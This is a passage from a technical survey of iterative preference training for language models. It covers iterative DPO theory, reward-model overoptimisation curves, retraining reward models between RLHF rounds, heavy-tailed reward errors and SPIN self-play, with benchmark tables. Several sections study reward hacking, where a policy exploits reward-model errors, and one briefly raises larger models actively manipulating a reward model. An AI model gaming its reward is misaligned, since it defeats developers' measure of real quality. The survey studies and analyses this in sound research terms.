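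A single round reduces the squared error in the weights to roughly a constant times C(r)/n. A policy with less error has better coverage, so the next batch reduces the error further. If n exceeds a threshold proportional to C(R), each round multiplies the error by a chosen factor η, until the error reaches a floor set by the batch size. Reaching an error of ε therefore takes about ln(R/ε)/ln(1/η) rounds.

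With R = 10, which suits β = 0.1, and ε = 0.1, this comes to five rounds if η = 1/e. If η = 0.1, it comes to only two, but the batches must be about 14 times larger. Ignoring constants, training on a fixed dataset needs C(R)/ε² = 100·C(R) pairs, while training on fresh samples needs about 4.6·C(R) in total when coverage is the bottleneck.

This is an unusual case in which a convergence theorem predicts about as many rounds as developers run, but it requires much larger batches than they use. If the unspecified constant is 1 and the developer accepts a 5% chance of failure, then with d = 4,096 and η = 1/e the theorem requires about 13 trillion pairs per round, even if coverage were perfect from the start. With only ten features it would still require about 50 million, whereas Shen and colleagues used 20,000.

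Kim and colleagues also propose a version that converges in two rounds. It draws half of its samples from the current policy and half from a distribution that the developer computes before training, which makes the estimates about equally precise in every direction. This removes the dependence on coverage. But the theorem applies only when ε is below roughly 1/d, which at d = 4,096 again requires trillions of pairs.

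### Exploration bonuses

Fresh samples help only if the policy produces answers worth learning from. If π_0 gives an excellent answer with probability one in a million, 20,000 pairs have about a 4% chance of containing it. A network may still learn from similar answers, but in the worst case there are none. Kim and colleagues cite proofs that any learner starting from π_0 may need a number of samples roughly equal to the coverage, which can grow exponentially as β shrinks.

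XPO (Xie and colleagues, 2024) responds to this by adding an optimistic term to the loss of iterative DPO. The term gives the policy credit for responses whose quality the data leaves uncertain, so that it tries them and collects labels. Shi, Zhou and Du (2024), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, describe XPO's guarantee as a bound on the number of samples. The guarantee, like Kim and colleagues' theorem, assumes that each update finds the exact maximum-likelihood solution.

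*Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* (Jia, 2026) combines exploration with a moving reference. A second policy samples responses about which the reward model is most uncertain, and the main policy then maximises its improvement over the reference under the least favourable reward model that fits the data. The theorem bounds the total shortfall in reward over K episodes by a term of order κd√K, where κ is at least 4 and each episode collects one pair. So at least one of the K policies is good, though not necessarily the last.

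Jia's practical version ran 300 episodes of 32 pairs, or 9,600 pairs. The reward model was a linear layer on a frozen language model, as the theorem assumes, so d is 4,096 for Llama 2. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on the average shortfall is more than 80 times the largest possible shortfall. The average score on five knowledge and reasoning benchmarks nevertheless rose from 48.4 before preference training to 52.7 after 100 episodes, 55.7 after 200 and 57.1 after 300. Online DPO scored 50.8 after 300 episodes, only about a point more than DPO on a fixed dataset.

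### Rates for particular samplers

Shi and colleagues study how the choice of response pairs affects optimisation when there is no sampling error. They measure the largest difference between a true reward gap and the gap that the policy implies, with rewards between 0 and 1. When pairs are sampled uniformly, this error is at most 0.588^T after T updates, which is 0.20 after three and 0.04 after six. They also construct a three-response case in which uniform sampling cannot converge faster than linearly.

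The proposed samplers mix uniformly sampled pairs with pairs that contrast a response training has made more likely with one it has made less likely. This gives quadratic convergence, meaning that once the error is small, each update roughly squares it. An error of 0.1 would shrink to 0.01 and then to 0.0001, up to a constant factor.

Here T counts gradient steps, so even a three-round run has a large T. However, each step uses the exact gradient, a sum over every possible pair of responses, and the proof makes the tabular assumption. The error is in units of reward, and dividing it by β gives the error in the log-odds. At β = 0.01, the bound after six steps allows an error of 4.1 nats, so the odds could be off by a factor of 60. The bound takes 14 steps to fall below 0.1 nats.

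Shi and colleagues treat ordinary DPO and DPO on samples from the current policy as versions of the same uniform sampler, with the same linear rate. This doesn't conflict with the coverage theorem, because fresh samples help by filling gaps in the data, and with exact gradients there are no gaps to fill. In a practical version with real samples, Shi and colleagues report improvements over ordinary DPO of more than 7.4% on a safety dataset and 5.4% on a set of general prompts.

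### Results round by round

Kim and colleagues tested their predictions on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct model, using a reward model for feedback. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, which adjust for judges' preference for longer answers. REBEL is a related method that fits changes in log-probability directly to differences in reward. The corrected version subtracts part of the reward that the policy has already incorporated.

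| Method | Reference | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | original | 32.0 | 39.8 | 43.2 | 45.4 | | |
| REBEL | latest | 32.0 | 40.8 | 43.0 | 43.8 | 43.6 | 42.9 |
| REBEL, corrected | latest | 32.0 | 39.0 | 42.2 | 42.7 | 43.9 | 44.1 |

Three passes of DPO over a fixed dataset reached 41.3, so fresh samples were ahead from the second round. In a separate test on summarisation, DPO on fresh samples improved quickly over five rounds, while DPO on the first round's data stalled and then got worse after one pass. Three points are too few to establish a rate of convergence, though the shrinking gains in the first row suggest it. It is also unclear whether the policy was approaching the theorem's target. If the response with the higher score is always labelled as preferred, the DPO loss has no finite minimum, and later rounds can move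 the policy just by training it for longer.

Kim and colleagues interpret REBEL's decline after round three as the collapse that the moving-reference formula predicts. The evidence for this is thin, because the drop is 0.9 points on 805 prompts, where sampling error alone is about 1.7 points for a single score. The settings also don't fit the explanation. β was 10⁻⁶ in the first round, 10⁻⁴ in the second and 10⁻² after that, so if each round were solved exactly, the first would contribute 99% of the accumulated reward term, and rounds four and five together only 0.02%. The collapse should therefore have come in round one, but it didn't, presumably because the learning rate and the number of steps limited how far the policy could move.

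Shen and colleagues compared many small rounds with a few large ones, using the same total number of pairs. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on prompts it had written, used a small ranking model to choose the pairs, and updated the reference every round. More rounds with less data in each gave higher peak performance and more stable training, although the benefit became marginal as the rounds got smaller. They settled on 20,000 pairs per round, or about 78 gradient steps.

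They suggest that more frequent updates help because both the samples and the reference are more recent, but their experiment can't separate the two effects. With a moving reference, doubling the number of rounds also halves the effective β, so the runs with more rounds had a weaker penalty as well as fresher data. Testing the same schedules with the original reference, or with β scaled up in proportion to the number of rounds, would show how much each contributes.

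### Longer answers

Shen and colleagues also found that responses grew longer over successive rounds, which eventually limited improvement. Some of this growth appears in a single round. Training on the model's own responses gave answers averaging 2,198 characters, compared with 1,623 for training on other models' responses labelled by the same ranker. The length-adjusted win rate was also higher, at 23.7% compared with 20.8%.

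Their explanation is that a model's own responses to a prompt resemble each other. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the two responses in a pair averaged 0.86, against 0.64 for pairs from other models. Such pairs are hard to rank, and DPO then widens a gap that may reflect little real difference. Shen and colleagues propose a loss that adjusts the target gap according to whether the reference policy agrees with the label, and it produced shorter answers with similar performance. For their main comparison, though, they chose the round with the best score on Arena-Hard, one of the benchmarks they report, so those results do not show whether the last round was the best.

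A moving reference could add to the problem because a small bias towards length would compound each round, as the example of long and short answers suggests. None of these studies tested this directly.

Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *RSPO*, reproduce results for an iterative DPO baseline on the same Mistral model:

| Stage | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) | Average length (characters) |
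|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 17.1 | 14.7 | 1,676 |
| Round 1 | 23.8 | 20.4 | 1,723 |
| Round 2 | 24.2 | 24.5 | 2,028 |
| Round 3 | 22.3 | 23.4 | 2,189 |

Nearly all of the gain in length-adjusted win rate came in the first round, when answer length barely changed. In the second round the raw win rate rose by four points and the adjusted rate by only 0.4, so most of that raw gain was probably due to longer answers. Both rates fell in the third round. The two game-based methods in the same comparison, SPPO and RSPO, improved in all three rounds, which makes it less likely that the model had reached its limit. SimPO, trained offline, scored 32.1, so the choice of loss can matter more than repeating the procedure.

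### How much of the benefit comes from fresh samples

Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, question whether fresh samples account for all of iterative DPO's advantage over DPO on a fixed dataset. Iterative DPO normally also uses a separate preference model to label new pairs, while DPO on a fixed dataset does not. If that model was trained on the same dataset, its labels add no information about people's preferences beyond what the dataset contains.

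In a controlled test, one reward model stood in for human preferences, both supplying the original labels and judging the results. The test compared three ways of training a 2.8-billion-parameter model. The first was ordinary DPO, and the second was iterative DPO with a third of the prompts in each round. The third, DP3O, used the fixed dataset but partly replaced its yes-or-no labels with probabilities from the preference model. Each win rate below is an average of comparisons with the starting model's answers and with the preferred answers in the dataset.

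| Method | Accurate labels (%) | 30% of labels flipped (%) | 45% of labels flipped (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, fixed dataset | 63.3 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| DP3O, fixed dataset | 68.0 | 59.6 | 39.9 |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 41.2 | 40.9 | 19.3 |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 61.8 | 44.2 | 12.8 |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 72.7 | 54.4 | 11.3 |

With accurate labels, iterative DPO finished 9.4 points ahead of ordinary DPO. DP3O closed half of that gap without drawing new samples. The other half may come from fresh samples, or from choosing the best and worst of several responses, which also increases the contrast within each pair. Zhang and colleagues attribute DP3O's gain to the preference model's simpler form. It gives each response one score from a single linear layer, while DPO must express the same judgement through the probability of every token, which makes wrong labels easier to memorise.

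The last column shows the effect of repetition when the preference model is bad. When 45% of the labels were wrong, every round made the policy worse, and it ended far below DPO on the fixed dataset. This is consistent with Kim and colleagues' theorem, since they note that the policy converges to the preferences of whatever supplies the labels, so faster convergence is a disadvantage when those preferences are wrong. At 30% noise, close to the level researchers suspect in some popular datasets, iterative DPO still improved each round and beat ordinary DPO, but it lost to DP3O.

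Fresh samples have therefore helped, as predicted, wherever the labels were reasonably accurate, although a separate preference model accounts for part of the gain. Improvement was steady in Kim and colleagues' DPO run and in Zhang and colleagues' test with accurate labels, but the Mistral baseline peaked in its second round. The theorems that predict continued progress assume a fixed and correct source of preferences and measure distance to the optimum under it. A developer running three rounds against an imperfect reward model therefore has to check after each round whether the answers have improved or only become longer.

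## Retraining the reward model between rounds of RLHF

Iterative DPO draws fresh samples from the policy but usually keeps the same reward model or judge throughout. In iterated RLHF, developers also retrain the reward model each round on new preference labels. Under separate limit theorems, the reward model approaches the true reward as the number of labels grows, and policy gradient, the family of algorithms that includes PPO, approaches the best policy as the number of updates grows. Together, these theorems still don't guarantee a good policy, because the reward model is accurate only on answers like those in its data, and reinforcement learning moves the policy away from those answers.

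### What a reward model learns in the limit

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse reward models of the form θ·φ(x,y), with d fixed features φ and adjustable weights θ as in Kim and colleagues' theorem. They assume Bradley–Terry preferences and realisability. With n comparisons, the typical (root-mean-square) error in the predicted reward gaps, taken over the pairs in the dataset, is at most

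C·√((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n))

with probability 1 − δ. C is an unspecified constant, and γ is the smallest slope that the sigmoid σ can have over the possible reward gaps, which is 0.197 if no gap exceeds 1. With C = 1 and d = 4,096, the bound falls to 1 at about 106,000 comparisons and to 0.1 at about 10.6 million.

The guarantee covers only the pairs in the dataset, so the error on an answer that rarely appears there can be large. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four possible answers in which a policy that always picks the highest-scoring one loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, however many comparisons the developer collects. If an answer wins its only comparison by luck, maximum likelihood can give it the highest reward the model class allows, and the policy will then choose it. In the same case, the loss shrinks at a rate of 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons, under a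 pessimistic variant that lowers each answer's score in proportion to the uncertainty about it.

Real reward models are networks that learn their features as well as the final weights. For nonlinear rewards, the error bound gains a term that depends on the network's curvature and doesn't shrink as the number of labels grows. Zhu and colleagues leave finding a bound that shrinks to zero as an open problem. They do show that the true parameters minimise the loss with infinite data, but a developer can't use that result to work out how close the learned parameters will be to the true ones after training on a hundred thousand labels.

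### Policy gradient with unlimited steps

Policy gradient repeatedly changes the policy's parameters in the direction that raises expected reward fastest. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proves that it converges to the best policy under the tabular assumption. For the standard softmax policy, which turns a table of scores into probabilities, the result was at first purely asymptotic.

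Policy gradient can be slow even with only two possible answers. Suppose their rewards are 1 and 0, and the policy starts by giving the better answer with probability one in a million. With exact gradients and a step size of 1, policy gradient needs about 500,000 updates to raise that probability to one half. The gradient is roughly proportional to the answer's current probability, so each update barely changes the probability of an answer that the policy almost never gives.

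A better starting policy doesn't always solve the problem. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, start from a policy that chooses uniformly among at most three actions in every state, and again allow exact gradients. Their construction is a chain of states with delayed rewards, where the policy can't learn the right action in one state until it has learned the right actions in earlier ones. The time to learn each state grows at least like the 1.5th power of the time for the state two places before it. Ignoring constants, if the first state takes 1,000 updates, the third takes about 32,000, the fifth 5.6 million and the seventh 13 billion. In total, bringing the average shortfall below 0.07 takes at least

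(c₁/η)·|S|^(2^(c₂H))

updates, where |S| is the number of states, η is the learning rate, H is the effective horizon (roughly how many steps ahead rewards still count), and c₁ and c₂ are constants. An earlier theorem had promised a rate of 1/ε for an error of ε, but its bound contained a factor that can be astronomically large in problems like this one.

Generating an answer token by token and scoring it only at the end also involves a long chain and a delayed reward. But the construction is a worst case, and language tasks may not resemble it. Developers rarely use plain policy gradient, either. PPO is closer to natural policy gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the policy's probabilities. In the two-answer case, natural policy gradient adds 1 to the log-odds with each update and needs only 14 updates.

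Li and colleagues list a bound for natural policy gradient of about H²/ε updates, which does not depend on the number of states. For answers of 256 tokens (H = 256) and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 655,000 updates, far more than a typical PPO run uses. If each whole answer counts as one action, H is 1 and the bound falls to about 10, but an exact update then requires the score of every possible answer.

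### Why the two limits do not combine

The policy gradient theorem takes the reward as given. When the reward comes from a learned model, the theorem's endpoint is the policy that scores highest under that model, even where the model's scores are wrong, so more optimisation can make the answers worse.

The policy doesn't have to move far for this to matter. At a KL divergence of 10 nats, half of its answers can be of a type that the reference policy gives once in two billion attempts. A reward model's training set of 100,000 pairs from the reference would almost certainly contain no answers of that type. The consistency theorem would apply if the developer collected new labels on the current policy's answers, but the policy changes again as soon as training resumes.

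### Overoptimisation curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the damage from overoptimising against a reward model. Because human labels are expensive, a reward model with 6 billion parameters labelled pairs of answers in place of people. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from those labels. The researchers then optimised policies against the small models and treated the large model's score as the true reward.

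The true reward first rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning it followed the curve

R(d) = d·(a − b·log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b are fitted constants. Larger reward models had a smaller b and so overoptimised less. The curve peaks at d* = e^(a/b − 1), where the gain is b·d*, and returns to the starting level at e·d*. In terms of KL divergence, a policy that travels about 7.4 times as far as the peak has lost everything it gained. Beyond that point the formula falls without limit, although this is an extrapolation from finite runs.

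Adding a KL penalty did not measurably raise the true reward at any given divergence. The penalty worked much like early stopping, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

They also used the curve to predict the effect of repeated rounds. If a and b stay the same each time the developer retrains the reward model, and the distances add up, splitting a total distance d into k rounds adds b·d·log k to the true reward. The table gives the predicted gain as a multiple of the best gain from a single round.

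| Rounds | Same total distance as one round | Every round continues to its own peak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 3 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 4 |
| 6 | 2.8 | 6 |

In the middle column, each round gains less than the one before, while in the last column the gain per round stays the same size indefinitely. Gao and colleagues say the result can hold only up to some maximum number of rounds, and they did not test it.

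Later papers report the same basic pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same curve to methods such as DPO that have no separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgements to measure quality. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across alignment methods and model sizes.

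Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of preference data, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean formula. They prove that with M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the true gain is at most

σ·√(2·min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ here is the standard deviation of true reward among answers and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit from K holds because moving a normal distribution by K nats can't raise its average by more than σ√(2K). The limit from M comes from counting. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, about 2pM of them relevant, and the best of N random draws from a normal distribution is on average at most σ√(2·log N) above the mean.

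With p = 1, the gain is at most 3.9σ with 1,000 comparisons, 4.2σ with 4,000, and 5.2σ with 300,000. Increasing the KL budget beyond 7.6, 9.0 and 13.3 nats, respectively, can't raise these limits.

In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied between 600 and 300,000 labels to models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The best true reward grew in line with √(log M), with R² between 0.95 and 0.99. For the smallest model, log M fitted about equally well, so the exact shape of the growth is less certain than its slowness. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted samples from a fixed policy rather than training one. The most samples they chose from was 8,192, and picking the best of these corresponds to a KL divergence of only 8 nats from that policy.

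The theorem assumes that the rewards of different answers are independent, so a label on one answer gives no information about similar ones. It also assumes that the developer chooses the pairs before seeing any labels. Iterated RLHF deliberately departs from this second assumption, because the labels from one round determine which answers the policy gives in the next.

### Four rounds with a simulated judge

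Wolf and colleagues tested whether retraining prevents overoptimisation. The policy was a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 million or, in some runs, 160 million. A reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced human judges. Before each round's 6,000 steps of PPO, the researchers collected preferences on 1,000 instructions and trained a new reward model from the same initial checkpoint. They used eight random seeds for every configuration except one, which had four. They scored the policies on 2,000 unseen instructions every 300 steps.

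β was 10⁻⁴, so a policy 200 nats from its starting point paid a penalty of only 0.02. The experiment therefore mostly shows what happens when almost nothing holds the policy back.

In the best-performing setup, the gap between learned and true reward narrowed every round. The true reward at a given KL divergence also improved, but for most methods the gains flattened after about three rounds. This loosely resembles the middle column of the table above, although the best-performing setup restarted the policy each round, so the distances did not accumulate across rounds as Gao and colleagues assumed. Some overoptimisation remained after four rounds with every method.

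Average scores can hide errors among the highest-scoring answers, so Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of learned and true scores. Within a round, the two distributions first converged, then diverged again as the policy moved further from the reference. They diverged fastest in the first round.

A developer can train the new reward model on the latest 1,000 preferences, on all preferences collected so far, or on a constant-size sample drawn equally from all rounds. Keeping everything worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. First-round policies had negative true scores beyond about 200 nats, while fourth-round policies stayed positive with all three options. Two of the options gave the reward model no more data in the fourth round than in the first, so fresh samples must have helped even without a larger dataset.

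The advantage of keeping all the comparisons may be unusually large here because data was so scarce. Gao and colleagues found that reward models of every size barely beat chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Wolf and colleagues' cumulative dataset reached that number in the second round, and the other two datasets never did. The two experiments used different models and prompts, so the threshold may not apply exactly.

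The policy can train against the newest reward model, the average score of all the models so far, their lowest score, or a single model made by averaging their weights. With 70-million-parameter reward models, none of the combinations clearly beat using the newest one. With 160 million parameters, the results of training against the average or lowest score improved a lot and came close to those from keeping all the data.

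Each round of policy training can start from the original fine-tuned model, from the latest policy, or from an interpolation between the previous round's starting and final weights. Restarting from the original was the most reliable. Policies that continued from an overoptimised one did not recover. Their average true score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round, while runs that sampled data the same way but restarted from the original improved every round. Interpolated runs improved steadily on average, but the most badly overoptimised seeds did not recover.

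According to Wolf and colleagues, the policy failed to recover because its entropy had fallen, meaning that its answers had become less varied after prolonged training. The two-answer example suggests why this would matter. If overoptimisation has made good answers extremely rare, even a perfect new reward model gives the policy little to learn from, because the policy seldom samples an answer worth reinforcing. Restarting avoids this problem but discards any useful training the policy had received.

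### Whether the loop settles

Wolf and colleagues treat repeated retraining of the reward model as performative prediction, the study of models whose predictions change the data they will later face. A reward model is performatively stable if training a policy against it, collecting new labels from that policy and retraining gives the same reward model again. An existing theorem guarantees that, under certain conditions, repeated retraining converges to a unique stable model at a linear rate. If each round halved the remaining distance to that model, four rounds would leave about 6% of the original distance.

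The theorem requires a smooth and strongly convex loss, which neural networks generally don't have. It also requires that a small change in the reward model cause only a small change in the policy's answers. Wolf and colleagues point out that PPO generally violates this. Their β of 10⁻⁴ makes the problem especially severe, since a change of 0.001 in a learned reward gap then multiplies the odds between two answers under the exact optimum by about 22,000. They conclude that linear convergence isn't guaranteed.

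A stable reward model could still be wrong about answers that the policy never gives. If it underrates an excellent answer, the policy avoids that answer, the next batch of labels does not include it, and retraining does not correct the mistake. So the loop could converge to a policy that is not the best one.

### What small models and a simulated judge leave untested

Policy size may matter less than one would expect. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that their true rewards peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This is weak evidence about much larger models, which might actively manipulate a reward model. Gao and colleagues warn that their curves could break down if that happened.

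The 200-nat figure is also unlikely to apply generally. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) studies training that rewards varied answers instead of penalising distance from the reference model. A Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters was severely overoptimised, while the 1-billion and 6.9-billion models had not collapsed at similar divergences. Developers therefore can't assume that a KL budget that is safe for one model is safe for another.

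The simulated judge probably makes the results look better than they would with people. It applies one fixed standard, whereas human labellers disagree, make mistakes and sometimes prefer an answer that only appears good. It is also a reward model, so it may share weaknesses with the models that learn from it. If both overrate long answers, training can make answers longer and longer while the "true" score rises. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup, which Wolf and colleagues largely follow, does not capture the mismatch between labels and what people actually want.

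### When errors have heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a limit theorem about errors in the reward model. The learned reward is U = V + X, where V is the true value of an answer and X is the reward model's error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. If X makes the learned reward heavy-tailed while V is light-tailed, there are policies with arbitrarily high learned reward, almost no KL divergence from the reference policy, and almost no gain in true value.

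The proof moves a small amount of probability onto answers with enormous scores. Suppose an answer from the reference policy has a 1/t³ chance of scoring above t. A policy that gives answers scoring above 1,000 one time in a hundred, and otherwise behaves like the reference, raises the average score by about 15 with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the reference. If it instead gives answers scoring above 1,000,000 one time in 100,000, the average rises by the same amount and the divergence falls to 0.0003 nats. If the chance of a score above t were e^(−t), both policies would raise the average by about 10 with a divergence of about 10 nats, so choosing rarer answers would not reduce the divergence needed for the same gain.

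The policy has barely moved, so the average of the light-tailed V can barely have changed. When the reward is heavy-tailed, the KL-penalised objective has no maximum for any positive β. The formula for π* also fails, because its normalising sum Z(x), the average of exp(r/β) under the reference policy, is infinite.

The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely raise both the reward and the divergence, in which case true value might still improve. A bounded reward rules the problem out. The reward is technically always bounded for a model with a limited answer length, because it has finitely many possible answers, but in practice the problem depends on whether the scores stay heavy-tailed far enough out for the policy to exploit them.

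The tested reward models mostly did not appear to have heavy-tailed scores. A 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia reward model and Starling 7B-alpha each scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. The scores were close to a normal distribution, except for an ambiguous result for Starling on random tokens. An automated search also looked for token sequences with unusually high scores. Producing the best sequence it found 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. However, samples of this size reveal little about events rarer than one in ten thousand, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so the distributions could still have heavier tails at more extreme scores.

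The limit is much more favourable for light tails. If X and V are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper bound, then true value grows without limit as β approaches zero. Overoptimisation should not happen under these conditions, but Gao and colleagues observed it. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely reason is that errors depend on the quality of the answer, but they also allow that Gao and colleagues' reward models may have had heavy tails.

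One of their examples shows how much independence matters. Suppose the true value V follows a standard normal distribution, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when V is between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. The reward model is right on average at every level of quality, and its errors have light tails. But a score of 10 almost always comes from a large error on an answer of ordinary quality, because a true value of 10 is far rarer. Kwa and colleagues say the average true value approaches 0 as one selects for ever higher scores. The limit should be 1, because selection still favours the top of the range where errors occur. In either case, true value stops improving while the score continues to rise.

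This kind of dependence can stall progress. If the answers with the largest errors are also worse than average, it can produce the declines that Gao and colleagues and Wolf and colleagues measured. Retraining on fresh samples can correct those errors once the policy starts to exploit them, which fits the improvement over four rounds. How quickly retraining corrects them depends on how many new errors the policy exploits in each round, and none of these theorems bounds that number.

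## Self-play against human demonstrations (SPIN)

The methods covered so far need a source of preferences, whether people, a reward model or a judge model. Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) needs only demonstrations, meaning prompts with example answers. In *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024), Chen, Deng and colleagues train the model to prefer the human answer to its own, then repeat with the new model. They prove that training stops exactly when the model's answers have the same distribution as the demonstrations. In experiments, most of the improvement comes in the first two or three rounds, and later rounds add little or do harm.

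### How a round works

The starting model has already been through SFT on the demonstrations. In each round, the current policy π_t writes an answer y′ to every prompt x, and the developer pairs it with the human answer y. The log-ratio gap from DPO then becomes

h = log[π(y|x)/π_t(y|x)] − log[π(y′|x)/π_t(y′|x)]

and the loss for one pair is −log σ(βh). This is the DPO loss with the human answer always preferred and the latest policy as the reference. Chen and colleagues describe the procedure as a game in which one player learns to tell human answers from generated ones, while its opponent tries to write answers that pass as human. The same model fills both roles, since the player trained in one round is the opponent in the next.

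### The theorem and its conditions

The theorem assumes that π_data, the distribution of human answers, is realisable. It also requires the loss to be convex and non-increasing in h, with a negative slope at h = 0. The result concerns the average loss over the whole distribution of answers, not over a finite dataset.

According to the first half, if π_t = π_data, then π_t already minimises the loss for any β. The two answers in a pair then come from the same distribution, so each pair is equally likely in either order. If the policy lowers the loss on a pair by favouring one answer, it raises the loss by at least as much when the order is reversed.

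The second half is weaker than the phrase "exactly when" suggests. If π_t differs from π_data, there is some β for which π_t does not minimise the loss. The proof shows that π_data has a lower loss than π_t when β is below a threshold that depends on the two policies. For example, if people give answer A 80% of the time and B otherwise, while the model picks each half the time, π_data has the lower loss only for β below about 2.4. At β = 5, π_t has a lower loss than π_data, although a smaller move from π_t towards π_data would still reduce the loss. The condition on β therefore matters only if the model cannot represent such intermediate policies.

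The theorem identifies a fixed point and gives no number of rounds. A second result in the same paper says more. If every round finds the exact minimum of the loss above, then

π_{t+1} ∝ π_t·(π_data/π_t)^(1/β)

so each round multiplies the remaining difference in log-odds by 1 − 1/β.

| β | Factor per round | Difference left after four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 | 41% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 6% |
| 1 | 0 | none |
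| 0.5 | −1 | 100%, switching sides each round |
| 0.1 | −9 | 6,561 times the original |

Chen and colleagues take this formula as further confirmation that training converges to π_data. Under the formula, training converges only for β above 0.5, and they used β = 0.1 in all but the last round. In the example with A and B, the exact solution at β = 0.1 would favour A by about a million to one after the first round and almost never give A after the second.

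Real runs do not swing like this, because a couple of passes over the training data at a low learning rate stop far short of the minimum of the loss. By the formula, a single exact round at β = 1 would reach π_data, so in theory there is little reason to repeat rounds. Developers need more rounds in practice because each one falls short of the exact solution.

### The demonstrations as a ceiling

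A policy that stops at π_data cannot be better than the demonstrations. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest a changing target as a way past it. In their experiment, the demonstrations came from UltraChat, a set of dialogues generated with OpenAI's Turbo models, so the limit was the quality of those models' responses rather than human performance.

On some prompts the model may already do better than the human demonstrations. *Formula SPIN* (Xie, 2026) applied self-play to writing spreadsheet formulas from plain-language requests. An inspection of 500 reference formulas found that about 18% could be shorter or more idiomatic. If the model wrote a better formula than one of these, SPIN would still train it to prefer the reference.

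SFT has the same ceiling, since π_data also minimises its loss. The two methods are even more alike at the start of each round, when h = 0 and every pair has equal weight. Because probabilities must add up to one, the gradient of the log-probability of the model's own answers averages to zero. Only the human answers contribute on average, so the expected SPIN gradient is β/2 times the SFT gradient. If a model reaches a point where the expected SFT gradient is zero, the expected SPIN gradient at the start of a round is also zero, even if the model is far from π_data. Any advantage of SPIN over SFT must come from later in a round, or from how the two methods behave on limited data.

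### The original experiment

Chen and colleagues started from Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model already trained with SFT on 200,000 UltraChat dialogues. They sampled 50,000 prompts from those dialogues and trained for four rounds, making two passes over the data in each. From the second round on, they also included the previous round's generated answers, which doubled the number of pairs to 100,000 per round. At 64 pairs per batch, training took about 10,900 gradient steps in total.

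| Round | β | Peak learning rate | Average of six benchmarks | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 58.14 | 26.76 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 60.80 | 35.10 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 62.12 | 35.78 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 62.97 | 38.06 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 63.16 | 38.97 |

More than three-quarters of the total gain came from two benchmarks, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and TruthfulQA (which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods). Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell slightly. DPO on about 62,000 preference pairs labelled by GPT-4 brought the same starting model's average to 61.31, which SPIN passed in its second round. Another pass of SFT lowered the average to 57.23.

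Training longer on the first round's data did not match a second round, and most of the improvement from that data came in the first two passes. Chen and colleagues conclude that repeated rounds are necessary. Fresh answers are a plausible reason for the second round's advantage, but a new round also updates the reference policy, which lets the model move further from its starting point under the same penalty. In this experiment, the second round also added data. The comparison does not separate these effects.

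The gains shrank from 2.66 points in the first round to 0.19 in the fourth, and Chen and colleagues suggest that the model had reached a limiting point. But they had cut the learning rate to a fifth for the last two rounds and raised β from 0.1 to 5 for the fourth. A pair's weight in the gradient falls to a fifth of its initial value when h reaches 22 nats at β = 0.1, but only 0.44 nats at β = 5. The fourth round would probably have changed the model very little even if it had not reached a limiting point.

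### Longer runs and rival methods

*SPACE* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) ran five rounds of SPIN starting from the same Zephyr model, along with self-play versions of IPO and SimPO. The paper's own method, also called SPACE, scores human and generated answers separately instead of scoring the gap between them. The table gives GSM8K accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
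|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 25.9 | 29.3 | 31.1 | 36.6 | 33.6 | 31.7 |
| Self-play IPO | 25.9 | 27.8 | 32.3 | 16.7 | 17.7 | 15.8 |
| Self-play SimPO | 25.9 | 34.3 | 31.1 | 25.8 | 26.3 | 23.1 |
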